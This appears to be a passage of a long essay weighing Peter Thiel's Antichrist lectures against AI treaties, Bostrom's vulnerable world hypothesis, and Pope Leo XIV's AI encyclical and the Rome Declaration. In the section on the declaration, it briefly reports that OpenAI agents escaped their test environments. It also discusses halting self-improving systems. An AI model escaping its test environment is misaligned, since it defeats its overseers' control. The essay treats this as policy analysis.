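Thiel identifies this state with the Antichrist through a Bible verse, 1 Thessalonians 5:3, in which people say "peace and safety" just before destruction comes. He calls these words the Antichrist's slogan. His Antichrist would look like a great humanitarian, perhaps even an effective altruist, and would talk constantly about Armageddon before offering to prevent it.

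In Thiel's account, campaigners who warn of catastrophe and ask for global rules are doing the Antichrist's work. In the second lecture he named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg as "the legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*. Since the Antichrist is a deceiver, most legionnaires would presumably not know they were serving him.

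The argument from the slogan "peace and safety" is weak even if one accepts the theology. Even if the Antichrist would promise safety, it doesn't follow that whoever promises safety serves the Antichrist, since fire brigades promise it too. Thiel concedes that peace and safety are not wrong in themselves, so he needs a way to tell a false promise from an honest one. The obvious way is to check whether the danger is real and whether the remedy would work, which everyone else in the debate is already arguing about.

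In their First Things essay, Thiel and Wolfe find an Antichrist for the nuclear age in Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, where the billionaire Adrian Veidt drops a giant fake alien on New York. It kills millions, and the Americans and Soviets form a world government to protect the planet. If the alien had been real, the two governments would have been right to cooperate. The comic illustrates well how a liar could use fear, but it isn't evidence of whether people who warn about AI are lying.

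### What Thiel takes from René Girard

Thiel's main teacher in these matters is René Girard, a French thinker who taught at Stanford. Girard held that people copy one another's desires and so fight over the same things. He argued that ancient societies restored peace by turning everyone's anger on a single victim, and that the Gospels undermined this method by showing that the victim was innocent. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* explains that, in Girard's view, the spread of Christianity therefore weakened an old restraint on violence and hastened the kind of breakdown that the Bible associates with the end times.

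Two of Thiel's ideas come fairly directly from Girard. The first is a tyrant who seems more Christian than Christ, based on Girard's Antichrist, who boasts of bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised but failed to deliver. The second is that if crowds are prone to madness, a world state is frightening because it would be the largest crowd possible.

Girard's ideas also fit poorly with Thiel's lectures. Girard taught that a crowd feels certain of its victim's guilt and that we should distrust this certainty, but Thiel named three people before a sold-out hall and blamed them for a threat to civilisation.

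### Why Yudkowsky, Thunberg and Bostrom

Thiel said in his opening lecture that the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been a Dr Strangelove, the mad scientist of Stanley Kubrick's film. Today's would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like "Greta or Eliezer". A year earlier, he had complained on Joe Rogan's podcast that people worried about Strangelove when they should worry about Greta, who wants everyone to ride a bicycle (*Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, 2024). He expected the "Greta-equivalent in AI" to be surprisingly powerful. He said he disliked effective altruists but that they were "winning the arguments".

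According to Fortune (2026), Thiel treats environmentalism, technology regulation and global governance as spiritual signs of one end-times struggle. That explains why Thunberg, the best-known environmental activist, appears in a lecture about technology. Yudkowsky is her counterpart for AI.

Thiel's words describe these people poorly, though. Thunberg told the US Congress in 2019 to listen to the scientists. Yudkowsky wants an international agreement to stop only one kind of science. "Luddite" is a poor fit for Bostrom, a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, but Thiel's best evidence comes from a paper Bostrom wrote.

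### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies with mixed effects, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they keep drawing, and they can't put a ball back.

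Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. Luckily, building one takes rare material and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb at home by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, some would have wanted to destroy a city and would have been able to.

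The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, nor can they reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people will do almost anything.

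Bostrom considers holding back dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but he thinks neither could protect the world in general. He says that would require extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. He imagines the policing as a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to anything suspicious in the recordings.

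"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" does link fear of technology to global surveillance, but Thiel leaves out that Bostrom's argument is conditional. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, only that nobody should be confident that there isn't. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for more surveillance and governance, which other considerations might outweigh, and he discusses the danger of despotism. Thiel also told Robinson that on Bostrom's view governments must force people "to not have too diverse a set of views". Bostrom was writing about motives, such as a wish to kill, and did not rely on changing them.

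Bostrom's tags are meant to stop weapons that one person could make in a kitchen. The most powerful AI is trained on big clusters, which inspectors can find without listening to anybody's conversations. If powerful AI became as easy to make as the imaginary bomb, Bostrom's reasoning about black balls would apply in full.

### The argument without the Antichrist

Thiel's secular argument against world government is much better than his theological one. He argues that a world government would have no rival to check it and that nobody could leave. He cites Lord Acton's remark about absolute power and corruption, and wonders what tax rates would be under such a government. An American who dislikes California's taxes can move to Texas, but a world state would be "like East Germany with no escape".

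He also argues that if people give up on new technology, the economy stops growing, and when people can gain only at one another's expense, they become nastier and easier for autocrats to rule. A ban on superintelligence would have this effect only if most future growth depends on superintelligence. Thiel has said AI is roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, and he wasn't sure it would end the stagnation he complains about. By that estimate, a ban would reduce growth far less than he fears. He could answer that nothing else is growing, so even a modest technology is worth protecting.

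Thiel himself separates the religious argument from the political one. In his third lecture, he said that only a religious argument could inspire people to resist a world state, according to the Washington Post's account in Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025). This claim about what motivates people may be true of some audiences, but it adds no evidence for the political argument.

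### Would a treaty become a world state?

Thiel's case against a treaty depends on the claim that common rules lead to a common government, and the history of arms control offers little support for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories as well as military sites, and governments may protect trade secrets during these visits. Any member can demand a surprise inspection in another member's territory, though none is known to have done so. The inspectorate has no troops, and a state can leave the convention on 90 days' notice.

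Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. In response, the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty too weak to be of much use to someone trying to rule the world.

One case supports Thiel's argument better. American prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had smeared toxic chemicals on the doorknob, car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. Bond was sentenced to six years in prison, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction in 2014. Officials can evidently apply a disarmament treaty far into private life. But a national court could still stop them, because the convention had put no world court above it.

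Thiel also told Rogan how nuclear power was restrained without a world government. In his account, India's bomb of the 1970s showed that civilian reactors were too close to weapons. Either the United States would keep a technology that it denied to others, or a single world government would have to regulate it. The compromise, he says, was that regulators made new reactors too expensive to build. He regrets the stagnation but grants that it was partly protective, which is close to what treaty advocates say about AI. If the world had kept accelerating, he says, "maybe we wouldn't be sitting here".

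Still, advocates can't rest their whole case on existing treaties. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. People who think that one violation could kill everyone won't accept an AI treaty that countries can leave so easily. Thiel objects to a world state because "there would be no outside left". That description is about right for building a superintelligence under the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, because members could also act against countries that refused to join. The draft leaves taxes, speech and nearly everything else outside its control.

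The surveillance he fears would depend on how efficient training becomes. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, then after five years a model as able as GPT-4 would need about 8 × 10²² operations instead of 2 × 10²⁵. A cluster at the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100 chips could perform that many in two months at full speed. The same arithmetic would apply to a model that, unlike GPT-4, was dangerous in the relevant way.

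Governments would have to hunt for ever smaller clusters unless they stopped people from finding more efficient methods. To enforce a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft, officials would need to know what certain scientists are studying and whom they share it with. Advocates should take Thiel's worry about surveillance most seriously when considering such a ban, because it restricts what people may find out as well as what they may build.

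Rejecting a treaty could also lead to tyranny, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to rule everyone without a world government. Thiel told Rogan that AI could give the Chinese Communist Party "even more control", although he thought its leaders might restrain the technology for fear of losing power. Governments have to compare the risk of a tyrant who uses AI with the risk of one who restricts it, without assuming in advance which one the Bible foretold.

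### A libertarian reading and a friend's defence

A writer for *Reason* listened to more than seven hours of the recordings and found the lectures surprisingly libertarian. Thiel introduced himself as a "humble classical liberal". In the third lecture, he gave tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as examples of an Antichrist-like system, and connected them to the mark of the beast, without which nobody in Revelation can buy or sell. He complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". The writer likens Thiel's view that governments grow by exploiting emergencies to the argument of *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book by the historian Robert Higgs.

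Some passages don't fit this reading well. Thiel praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s as a rogue agency. He also preferred an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff" to what he called lame libertarian abstractions.

The libertarian reading makes the lectures more coherent, but it weakens the case against AI treaties in particular. If tax treaties are already part of the system through which the Antichrist would rule, that system has existed for decades without producing a world tyrant, and an AI treaty would be one more addition to it.

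Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, offers a more philosophical defence in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He borrows from Kant the idea that people can't think without concepts. Someone learning a complex game, for example, starts with a crude model of good strategy and improves it by playing. Lonsdale argues that the Antichrist is a model of this kind, and that it helps leaders think about how a one-world state of total "safety" might arise, even if they don't believe in a literal Antichrist.

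Lonsdale also stresses that Thiel's warning applies to his own side. Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians mentions a *katechon*, or restrainer, of the "man of sin". Thiel considers the United States the natural candidate for both the *katechon* and the Antichrist, since a country strong enough to prevent a world state might become one.

This is a reasonable way to use an old text, and it doesn't require believing in prophecy. But players improve their models by losing games, and Lonsdale doesn't mention any event that would make Thiel revise his model. Instead, he relies on Thiel's record of spotting Facebook, SpaceX and Donald Trump early. One reader commented on the post that an early investment in Facebook is no reason to trust someone's predictions about the end of the world.

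### His money and his old allies

Many critics point out that the Antichrist Thiel describes would cost Thiel money. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* calls his vision of the apocalypse predictably self-serving. Thiel does have a financial interest in AI. The person who transcribed the Rogan interview describes him as a founding investor in OpenAI and a major investor in DeepMind.

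Thiel's position is stranger because Palantir sells surveillance technology to governments. Michaelson's *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist* quotes a 2004 article in which Thiel hoped that the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services would bring "a truly global pax Americana". Thiel half admits the problem in the transcripts behind The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’*, where he says that companies like PayPal and Palantir get "partially co-opted".

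These critics are judging an argument by the speaker's motives, as Andreessen did. Someone who would lose money from a treaty can still be right that it would lead to tyranny. A speaker's interests matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word, but anyone can read a draft treaty or Paul's letters for themselves.

Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, in 2005. In 2006 the two men and Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford, and in 2013 Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit. Gizmodo's writer concludes that if someone like Yudkowsky turns out to be the Antichrist, Thiel will have only himself to blame. Thiel is entitled to change his mind, as Yudkowsky did, but he funded Yudkowsky's AI research and so can hardly have mistaken him for an enemy of all science.

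### What the Bible passages say

The theological objections mostly concern Thiel's use of his texts. Michaelson points out that in 1 Thessalonians "peace and safety" is the talk of people who don't see the day of the Lord coming, not the Antichrist's slogan. Paul writes that the day will come like a thief in the night, but that his own readers are awake and expect it. On this reading, the complacent are in trouble and the people who warn of disaster are the faithful, so the verse fits an AI executive who promises that everything will be fine at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky.

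Thiel also relies on Daniel 12:4, "many shall run to and fro, and knowledge shall be increased", which he reads as a prophecy of globalisation and scientific progress. Isaac Newton read the verse similarly. Michaelson, translating the Hebrew, thinks it more likely describes confused masses and multiplying error.

The word "antichrist" comes from the letters of John. A writer for the Christian site Seen & Unseen explains that John meant every spirit that doesn't acknowledge Jesus as Lord. That definition would include many people in Silicon Valley, regardless of their views on regulation. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife notes that Paul never explains what the restrainer is. Yudkowsky told the Washington Post that authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

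Thiel's view of the Antichrist as a world tyrant is more traditional than his critics suggest. Church Fathers such as Hippolytus and Origen already identified the Antichrist with the final world tyrant in Daniel. Thiel adds the new claim that asking for technology regulation prepares the way for the Antichrist.

The tradition has a bad record of identifying the Antichrist, however. Thiel and Wolfe themselves list earlier suspects, including Nero, the Prophet Muhammad, various popes, Peter the Great, Napoleon and Franklin D. Roosevelt, none of whom brought about the end of the world. Anyone who counts failed predictions of doom against Yudkowsky should also count these failed identifications, which go back much further, against Thiel.

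### Negotiating with the Antichrist

Someone who dislikes a draft treaty would normally ask for changes, such as an expiry date or a court that can overrule the inspectors. Thiel's framing gives his followers a reason to reject the treaty even with those changes. If the Antichrist comes disguised as a humanitarian, generous safeguards might make the disguise better, so no clause could prove that the treaty was harmless. The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* accuses Thiel of bringing "a dangerous dose of extremism" into the culture war. A more practical worry is that politicians who believe their opponents serve the devil cannot compromise with them over inspection rules.

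Thiel's practical advice is more moderate than his theology. He told Robinson that he doesn't want to end globalisation, and that countries should perhaps have trade treaties, as long as the negotiators don't believe in free trade and will hold out for better terms. An AI treaty could benefit from similar negotiators, who would insist on a narrow definition of what is banned and ask who oversees the inspectors.

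In the essay, too, Thiel and Wolfe reject both the Antichrist and Armageddon. They hope for a third way but describe it only as new miracles, new technologies and "strange new possibilities". A limited treaty with strong protections against its enforcers might be such a way, but Thiel would have trouble recommending it to an audience he has taught to regard its supporters as legionnaires of the Antichrist.

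## Pope Leo XIV's call to disarm AI and the reaction to it

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published a long teaching document on AI. Two months later a group that included Nobel laureates met on a papal estate and called for a treaty on AI in nuclear weapons systems and for a coordinated slowdown. Thiel, who sees the Antichrist behind such proposals, has responded with both theological arguments and claims about China and the Church's abuse scandals.

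### What Leo asks for

Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is an encyclical, a letter setting out Catholic teaching, about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later. Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum* in response to the misery of factory workers. It defended fair wages and workers' associations, and it also defended private property against the socialists. Two days after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken the name Leo partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution.

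That history suggests he sees AI largely as an issue of work and power. A wire report on the launch, editorji's *AI needs moral oversight beyond tech labs, says Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah*, lists job losses, concentrated technological power and the risks of autonomous systems among the encyclical's concerns. Leo starts from the Catholic belief that people have dignity because God made them in his image, but someone could share all of these concerns without believing in God or expecting AI to kill everyone.

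According to Tuddenham, Leo has also warned that growing reliance on AI could change what it means to be human. This worry depends more on a particular view of human nature, and transhumanists would welcome some of the changes he fears.

Leo compares two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, in Genesis, people who share one language build a tower to make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. Nehemiah returns to a ruined Jerusalem and organises its families to rebuild the walls, many of them repairing the stretch opposite their own house. The projects differ in whom the work is for and who has a say in it. Both groups are builders, so the comparison isn't a condemnation of technology as such.

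Opponents of world government could use the same stories. The builders of Babel are a united humanity, and God's remedy is to divide them, which Thiel could fairly quote in a lecture. Nehemiah is more use to a treaty advocate, because each household keeps charge of its own part of a common defence. Even he needed a permit from the king of Persia, though. (His builders also worked with one hand and held a weapon in the other, so as an image of disarmament the story needs some care.)

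Leo says AI should be "disarmed". He has used similar language since his first evening as pope, when he wished the crowd in St Peter's Square an "unarmed and disarming" peace and called it the peace of the risen Christ. A disarming person, in this sense, gives others a reason to lower their weapons. If he means the word in the same sense when he applies it to AI, it covers both autonomous weapons and the AI race, in which each company or state speeds up because it fears that the others will.

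The Vatican was interested in international rules before Leo became pope. In December 2023 Pope Francis asked states to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. In July 2026 the *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) introduced a video presentation of the encyclical at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which the UN's telecommunications agency organises, so he evidently wanted diplomats as well as Catholics to hear him. But a moral appeal can't replace a treaty text, which has to specify details such as limits on the number of chips.

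### Anthropic at the launch

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican launch. His research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network do, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book starts from the lack of that knowledge. "We need moral voices that the incentives cannot bend," he said, according to editorji. The remark is striking from a co-founder of an AI company because it implies that the incentives do bend the companies.

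The scene closely fits Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers, with a church in the role of the Baptists. A company that wanted rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford would benefit from a pope's support. But Olah was not lobbying for a particular rule in these remarks, and a slowdown that inspectors enforced on every leading developer would cost Anthropic a good deal.

The Church and Anthropic may also want different things. "If this technology is coming, it must go well," Olah said, more or less taking its arrival for granted and focusing on how to steer it. Someone who wants to disarm the race can also ask whether the technology should come at all, or so soon. Anthropic's chief executive narrowed the gap in September by calling for a slower pace, but a company can change its mind about pace when a competitor catches up.

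L'Avvenire, the newspaper of Italy's Catholic bishops, warned against letting technology leaders define their own ethical limits, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). The newspaper was responding to Thiel's visit to Rome, but the warning also applies to companies friendly to the Church. In 2020 a Vatican academy persuaded Microsoft and IBM to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of voluntary principles. Nothing in those principles prevented Microsoft from later investing billions of dollars in OpenAI.

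### The Rome Declaration

On 14 and 15 July 2026 the Vatican hosted an assembly of more than 200 people on AI and nuclear war at Borgo Laudato si', on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo. Participants included 30 Nobel laureates and representatives of large technology companies, according to Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026). On 16 July participants signed the Rome Declaration on the Capitoline Hill, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*. Nobel Peace Prize winners Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon, were among the signatories, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

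*Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) contains four demands that directly concern limits on AI. Each leaves open a question that negotiators would have to settle.

| Demand | Who would have to act | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems | States | Which uses are reckless |
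| No fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it | Developers and governments | Who decides whether the means would work |
| A coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, with verification and evaluations | Governments, companies and international organisations | How slow, from when, and for which systems |
| Published principles for how models behave, with liability for breaking them | Developers | Which courts would hear the cases |

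The nuclear demand is the only one for a treaty on AI, and its key word, "reckless", is weak because no general staff will describe its own software that way. The signatories add a firmer rule, that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch. But that would still allow a machine to sift the radar data, report an attack and leave a president four minutes to respond. The signatories recognise that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement, and they ask states to extend decision time and end launch-on-warning.

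The demand on self-improvement has a similar gap because, without an outside inspector, it depends on the developer's own confidence that it can halt its system. A company could say that it had a way to do this, then carry on. OpenAI presumably thought it could stop its agents that escaped their test environments that same month.

The fourth demand would divide the industry. Publishing principles takes little effort, and a company that has already done so might welcome a rule that made its rivals do the same. But accepting liability whenever a model departs from those principles would be expensive for every company, because nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave.

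For a document adopted on the pope's estate, the declaration contains very little religion. The signatories name Leo once and credit him with "invoking values shared across religious traditions". His phrase "unarmed and disarming peace" began as a description of the peace of the risen Christ, and here it has become something a Buddhist or an atheist could sign. God does not appear. The closing appeal, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", comes from the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955. Russell also wrote *Why I Am Not a Christian*. (The drafters misspelt the title of the encyclical, which suggests that no one in the Vatican proofread the text.)

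Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026) presents the experts as following the pope. They borrowed his phrase, but scientists were asking for arms control decades before he was a bishop, so scientists probably influenced him too.

The signatories class ungoverned AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to human survival, but the main danger they describe differs from Yudkowsky's. They fear that AI will shorten the time for decisions in a nuclear crisis, help attackers break into critical systems and flood the public with false information, and that states will stop trusting one another as a result. None of this requires a machine smarter than people, and nuclear missiles and cyberattacks already exist, so a reader who finds superintelligence far-fetched can still accept most of the argument.

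The Church's main practical contribution may have been to bring these people together. The Nobel-winning physicist Brian Schmidt said that nobody else could have assembled such a mixed group, and added, "I might reach a million people. But the Pope can reach 2 billion," according to Religion Watch's *On/File*. Studies of an earlier encyclical show that reaching people is easier than persuading them. Both audiences also include few of the officials who would have to negotiate a verification system.

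### Thiel's lectures in Rome

Thiel had gone to Rome in March, two months before the encyclical came out, to lecture on the Antichrist within walking distance of St Peter's. He had already called Leo "a woke American pope", according to The Advocate. Thiel is not a Catholic, and his parents raised him as an evangelical. The lecture was bound to attract attention because Protestants have long looked for the Antichrist in Rome. According to Arc, Martin Luther said that the institution of the papacy was the Antichrist.

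Catholic institutions quickly distanced themselves from Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures in Rome. The pontifical university where Leo wrote his doctoral thesis denied that it was hosting them, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV. The Catholic University of America said it was not a sponsor, although the Cluny Institute, an independent project housed there, had helped organise the lectures. Some Catholics clearly wanted to hear Thiel. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that some Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous".

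The best-known reply came from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*, a hostile account, gives his essay's title as "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?" and treats the essay as a wake-up call from the Vatican. That overstates its standing, because an adviser's essay is not a Church ruling. No church court will try Thiel, a Protestant investor, for heresy, which canon law defines as a baptised person's obstinate denial of a truth that the Church requires Catholics to believe.

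Benanti's other descriptions of Thiel are mostly political. He called Thiel a "political theologian" within Silicon Valley, and e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) reports that he compared the Rome project to a "theological regime change". On this view, Thiel was trying to change who gets to say what Christianity requires of governments. That suspicion is reasonable, given that Thiel lectures on the subject near the Vatican, but it doesn't show that his reading of the Bible is wrong. "Heresy" is also a religious label for an opponent, and using it can cut off debate about AI rules as quickly as using "cult" can.

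The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro was more interested in how an investor comes to speak with such authority. In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, Spadaro (2026) writes that one has to begin with the "slippage, from capital to sacred text". Success in business does not make anyone a good interpreter of Revelation, and listeners may forget this when the speaker is very rich. The same caution applies to a pope who talks about technology, because his training in theology and canon law gives him no special insight into neural networks.

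### The essay on Benedict XVI

Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe extended the argument in the August/September issue of First Things (2026), an American journal of religion and public life. The essay went online on 15 July, while the Nobel laureates were meeting at Castel Gandolfo. Thiel writes that he expected the Church to ignore his Rome lectures but found photographers waiting outside, according to Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026).

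In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, Thiel and Wolfe write mainly about Benedict XVI (Joseph Ratzinger), the pope before Francis and Leo. They argue that Benedict believed he was living near the end of time but never said so plainly enough. "It is not my place to tell the Church what time it is," Thiel says. "Benedict already did that." In their view, Benedict could have taught young people about the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the end, to prepare them to face it with hope.

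A Catholic reader at VoegelinView says the two missed no detail in their research, from Ratzinger's early dissertation on Saint Bonaventure's theology of history to his use of Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist in a 1988 New York lecture. They also found the 2007 Lenten meditations in which Cardinal Giacomo Biffi reminded Benedict and his officials that Solovyov's Antichrist is a pacifist, an environmentalist and a friend of all religions. So Thiel did not invent the idea of a humanitarian Antichrist, which Biffi had presented to a pope long before anyone was drafting AI treaties.

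If Benedict thought the end times were near, it is hard to explain why he said so little about them. One of Thiel and Wolfe's explanations is that a respected scholar who talks about the Antichrist risks his career. That may be true of a young professor in Germany, but a pope has no further promotion to seek. Explaining silence as timidity is also risky because it lets an interpreter attribute almost any opinion to someone who never expressed it. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* objects that Thiel and Wolfe's essay treats theologians who believe in peace and dialogue between religions as "antichrist", and singles out Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian and former colleague of Ratzinger's.

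Benedict was not silent about world government, and he came out in favour of it. In his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* he wrote of an urgent need for "a true world political authority" to manage the economy, disarmament, migration and the environment. He wanted law to bind this authority and wanted it to respect subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a higher body should leave to lower ones whatever they can do for themselves. Anyone who wants Benedict as a witness against global rules has to deal with that passage. He knew Solovyov's story thoroughly and still thought that some problems needed a common authority. In the 1988 lecture he had used the story to warn against a certain kind of biblical scholar. (Solovyov's Antichrist has an honorary doctorate in theology from Tübingen, where both Ratzinger and Küng taught.)

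Many conservative Catholics were unhappy with the passage when it appeared. George Weigel, an American biographer of John Paul II, complained that the encyclical offered no insight into how such an authority would operate, and blamed Vatican officials who in his view had an unexamined faith in transnational government. Conservatives can make the same objection to the Rome Declaration, which lacks thresholds and courts, without invoking the Antichrist. Subsidiarity gives them a better test, which is whether nations could handle a particular danger alone. On its own, a country can regulate chatbots in schools but can't stop a rival from putting AI in charge of missiles.

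Other Catholics suspected Thiel of invoking Benedict XVI to oppose Leo XIV. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that he misunderstands Benedict, and that a pope in the service of a US president would harm both the country and the Church. Fortune (2026) credits Thiel's essay with "genuine theological seriousness" but finds that its Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. That resemblance is a fair reason to check Thiel's reading of Benedict against Benedict's own texts, which pose the most serious problems for it.

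### Does the pope help China?

In Aspen, Colorado, Thiel said that the pope was working for the Chinese communists. This accusation does not rely on the Bible, and it is aimed at people who have no interest in biblical prophecy. Thiel could have meant that Leo takes instructions from Beijing, or that Leo's advice would benefit Beijing whether he intends it or not.

The first meaning is unlikely, because the Holy See is one of about a dozen governments that recognise Taiwan, a position a Chinese agent would oppose. The suspicion stems from a 2018 agreement, signed under Francis, that gives Beijing a say in choosing China's Catholic bishops. The Vatican has renewed it several times. Joseph Zen, a retired bishop of Hong Kong, called it a betrayal of Catholics who had stayed loyal to Rome under persecution. Even if he is right, the agreement has no apparent connection to AI.

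A pope can put pressure on politicians in the United States, where Catholics are a large group of voters and the press reports what he says. China has perhaps ten million Catholics, the state supervises their churches, and its leaders face no electoral pressure over an encyclical. If Leo's words slow AI development at all, they will probably slow it in the United States first. Thiel's conclusion would follow if Leo or the Nobel laureates wanted one side to stop alone.

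The Rome Declaration calls for a coordinated slowdown in which American companies would slow down only if Chinese companies did too, with inspectors checking both. The proposal depends on those checks, but the declaration doesn't say what they would be. Until they exist, an American company that slowed down in response to the appeal would fall behind Chinese competitors. Supporters could answer most of Thiel's objection by saying clearly that no company should slow down without verification that its competitors are doing the same.

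In October 2023 China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, proposing that AI stay under human control and that the UN discuss an international institution to govern it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. At first glance, these proposals seem to support Thiel, since the pope and the Chinese Communist Party both want global governance of AI.

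The Chinese initiative and the Rome Declaration have different purposes. The Chinese initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, which is mainly a complaint about American limits on chip exports. It asks for wider access to the technology and does not ask anyone to slow down. The Rome Declaration comes closest to this position when it calls for ways to share AI's benefits, and a hawk could reasonably ask whether that means sending chips to China. There is no sign that Beijing is behind the idea of a slowdown. China did not sign the September 2026 call for an inspection body, and in 2024 it declined to endorse a blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries supported.

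China may be staying out because it wants others to bind themselves. If so, that is a reason to insist on Chinese participation, as the drafters at Yudkowsky's institute do. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Rome signatories want to turn something like that statement into a treaty. Since an American president agreed to the principle, it would be odd to call their proposal a Chinese project.

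Thiel's Aspen charge is also hard to reconcile with what he told Joe Rogan in 2024, that China's leaders might restrain AI for fear of losing power. If he was right, those leaders have their own reason to keep an agreement, and a joint slowdown would be less dangerous for the United States than he now suggests.

### The Nashville lectures

Thiel questioned Leo's motives in two closed-door lectures in Nashville, on 28 September and 5 October 2026. Politico obtained recordings, which Tuddenham summarises. Thiel said that many people know AI is unpopular and want to "leverage that to boost their own popularity", naming Barack Obama and the pope. He also claimed that Leo had taken up AI to distract from the sexual abuse of children in the Church.

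The Vatican's record doesn't fit well with the claim that it took up AI to distract from the abuse scandals. Its academy launched the Rome Call in February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, when few voters had an opinion about AI and the subject would hardly have made a popular distraction. Francis asked for a treaty in 2023, and Leo raised the subject within two days of his election. The scandals are much older than any of this, so it is impossible to rule out that someone in Rome welcomed a change of subject. Even if that was the motive, AI could still threaten jobs and shorten decision times in a nuclear crisis.

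Thiel also applies different standards to himself and to the pope. He presents the Antichrist as a subject that respectable people avoid, which makes his own interest in it look brave. But when Leo takes up a subject that many people care about, Thiel treats its popularity as grounds for suspicion. This suspicion is somewhat consistent with his theology, in which the Antichrist wins by being popular. He had not dropped that theology in Nashville, where he still warned of a world government.

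Thiel's tone had changed, however. In Nashville he said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". When he called them legionnaires of the Antichrist, he at least acknowledged that they were winning arguments, whereas calling them brainwashed implies that they have no arguments to answer. The new charge is close to Andreessen's cult charge from 2023, and a listener can accept it, or the one about Leo and the scandals, without any interest in the end of the world.

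### What the pope's support does to the cult label

Leo's support makes it harder to say that only a closed circle in the San Francisco Bay Area wants limits on AI. The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members and came to the subject through its own teaching on labour and war, including an encyclical from 1891, rather than through LessWrong. Catholics can object to a machine launching a missile without relying on Bostrom's estimates of future digital people.

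His support is much weaker evidence about whether AI will escape human control, because he relies on experts for that, as nearly everyone does. If some of those experts are scientists who also signed the earlier warnings, adding the pope to the list of worried authorities partly counts them twice. He has more standing on questions that the experts can't settle, such as what a company owes the people it replaces, or whether anyone may let a machine decide to kill.

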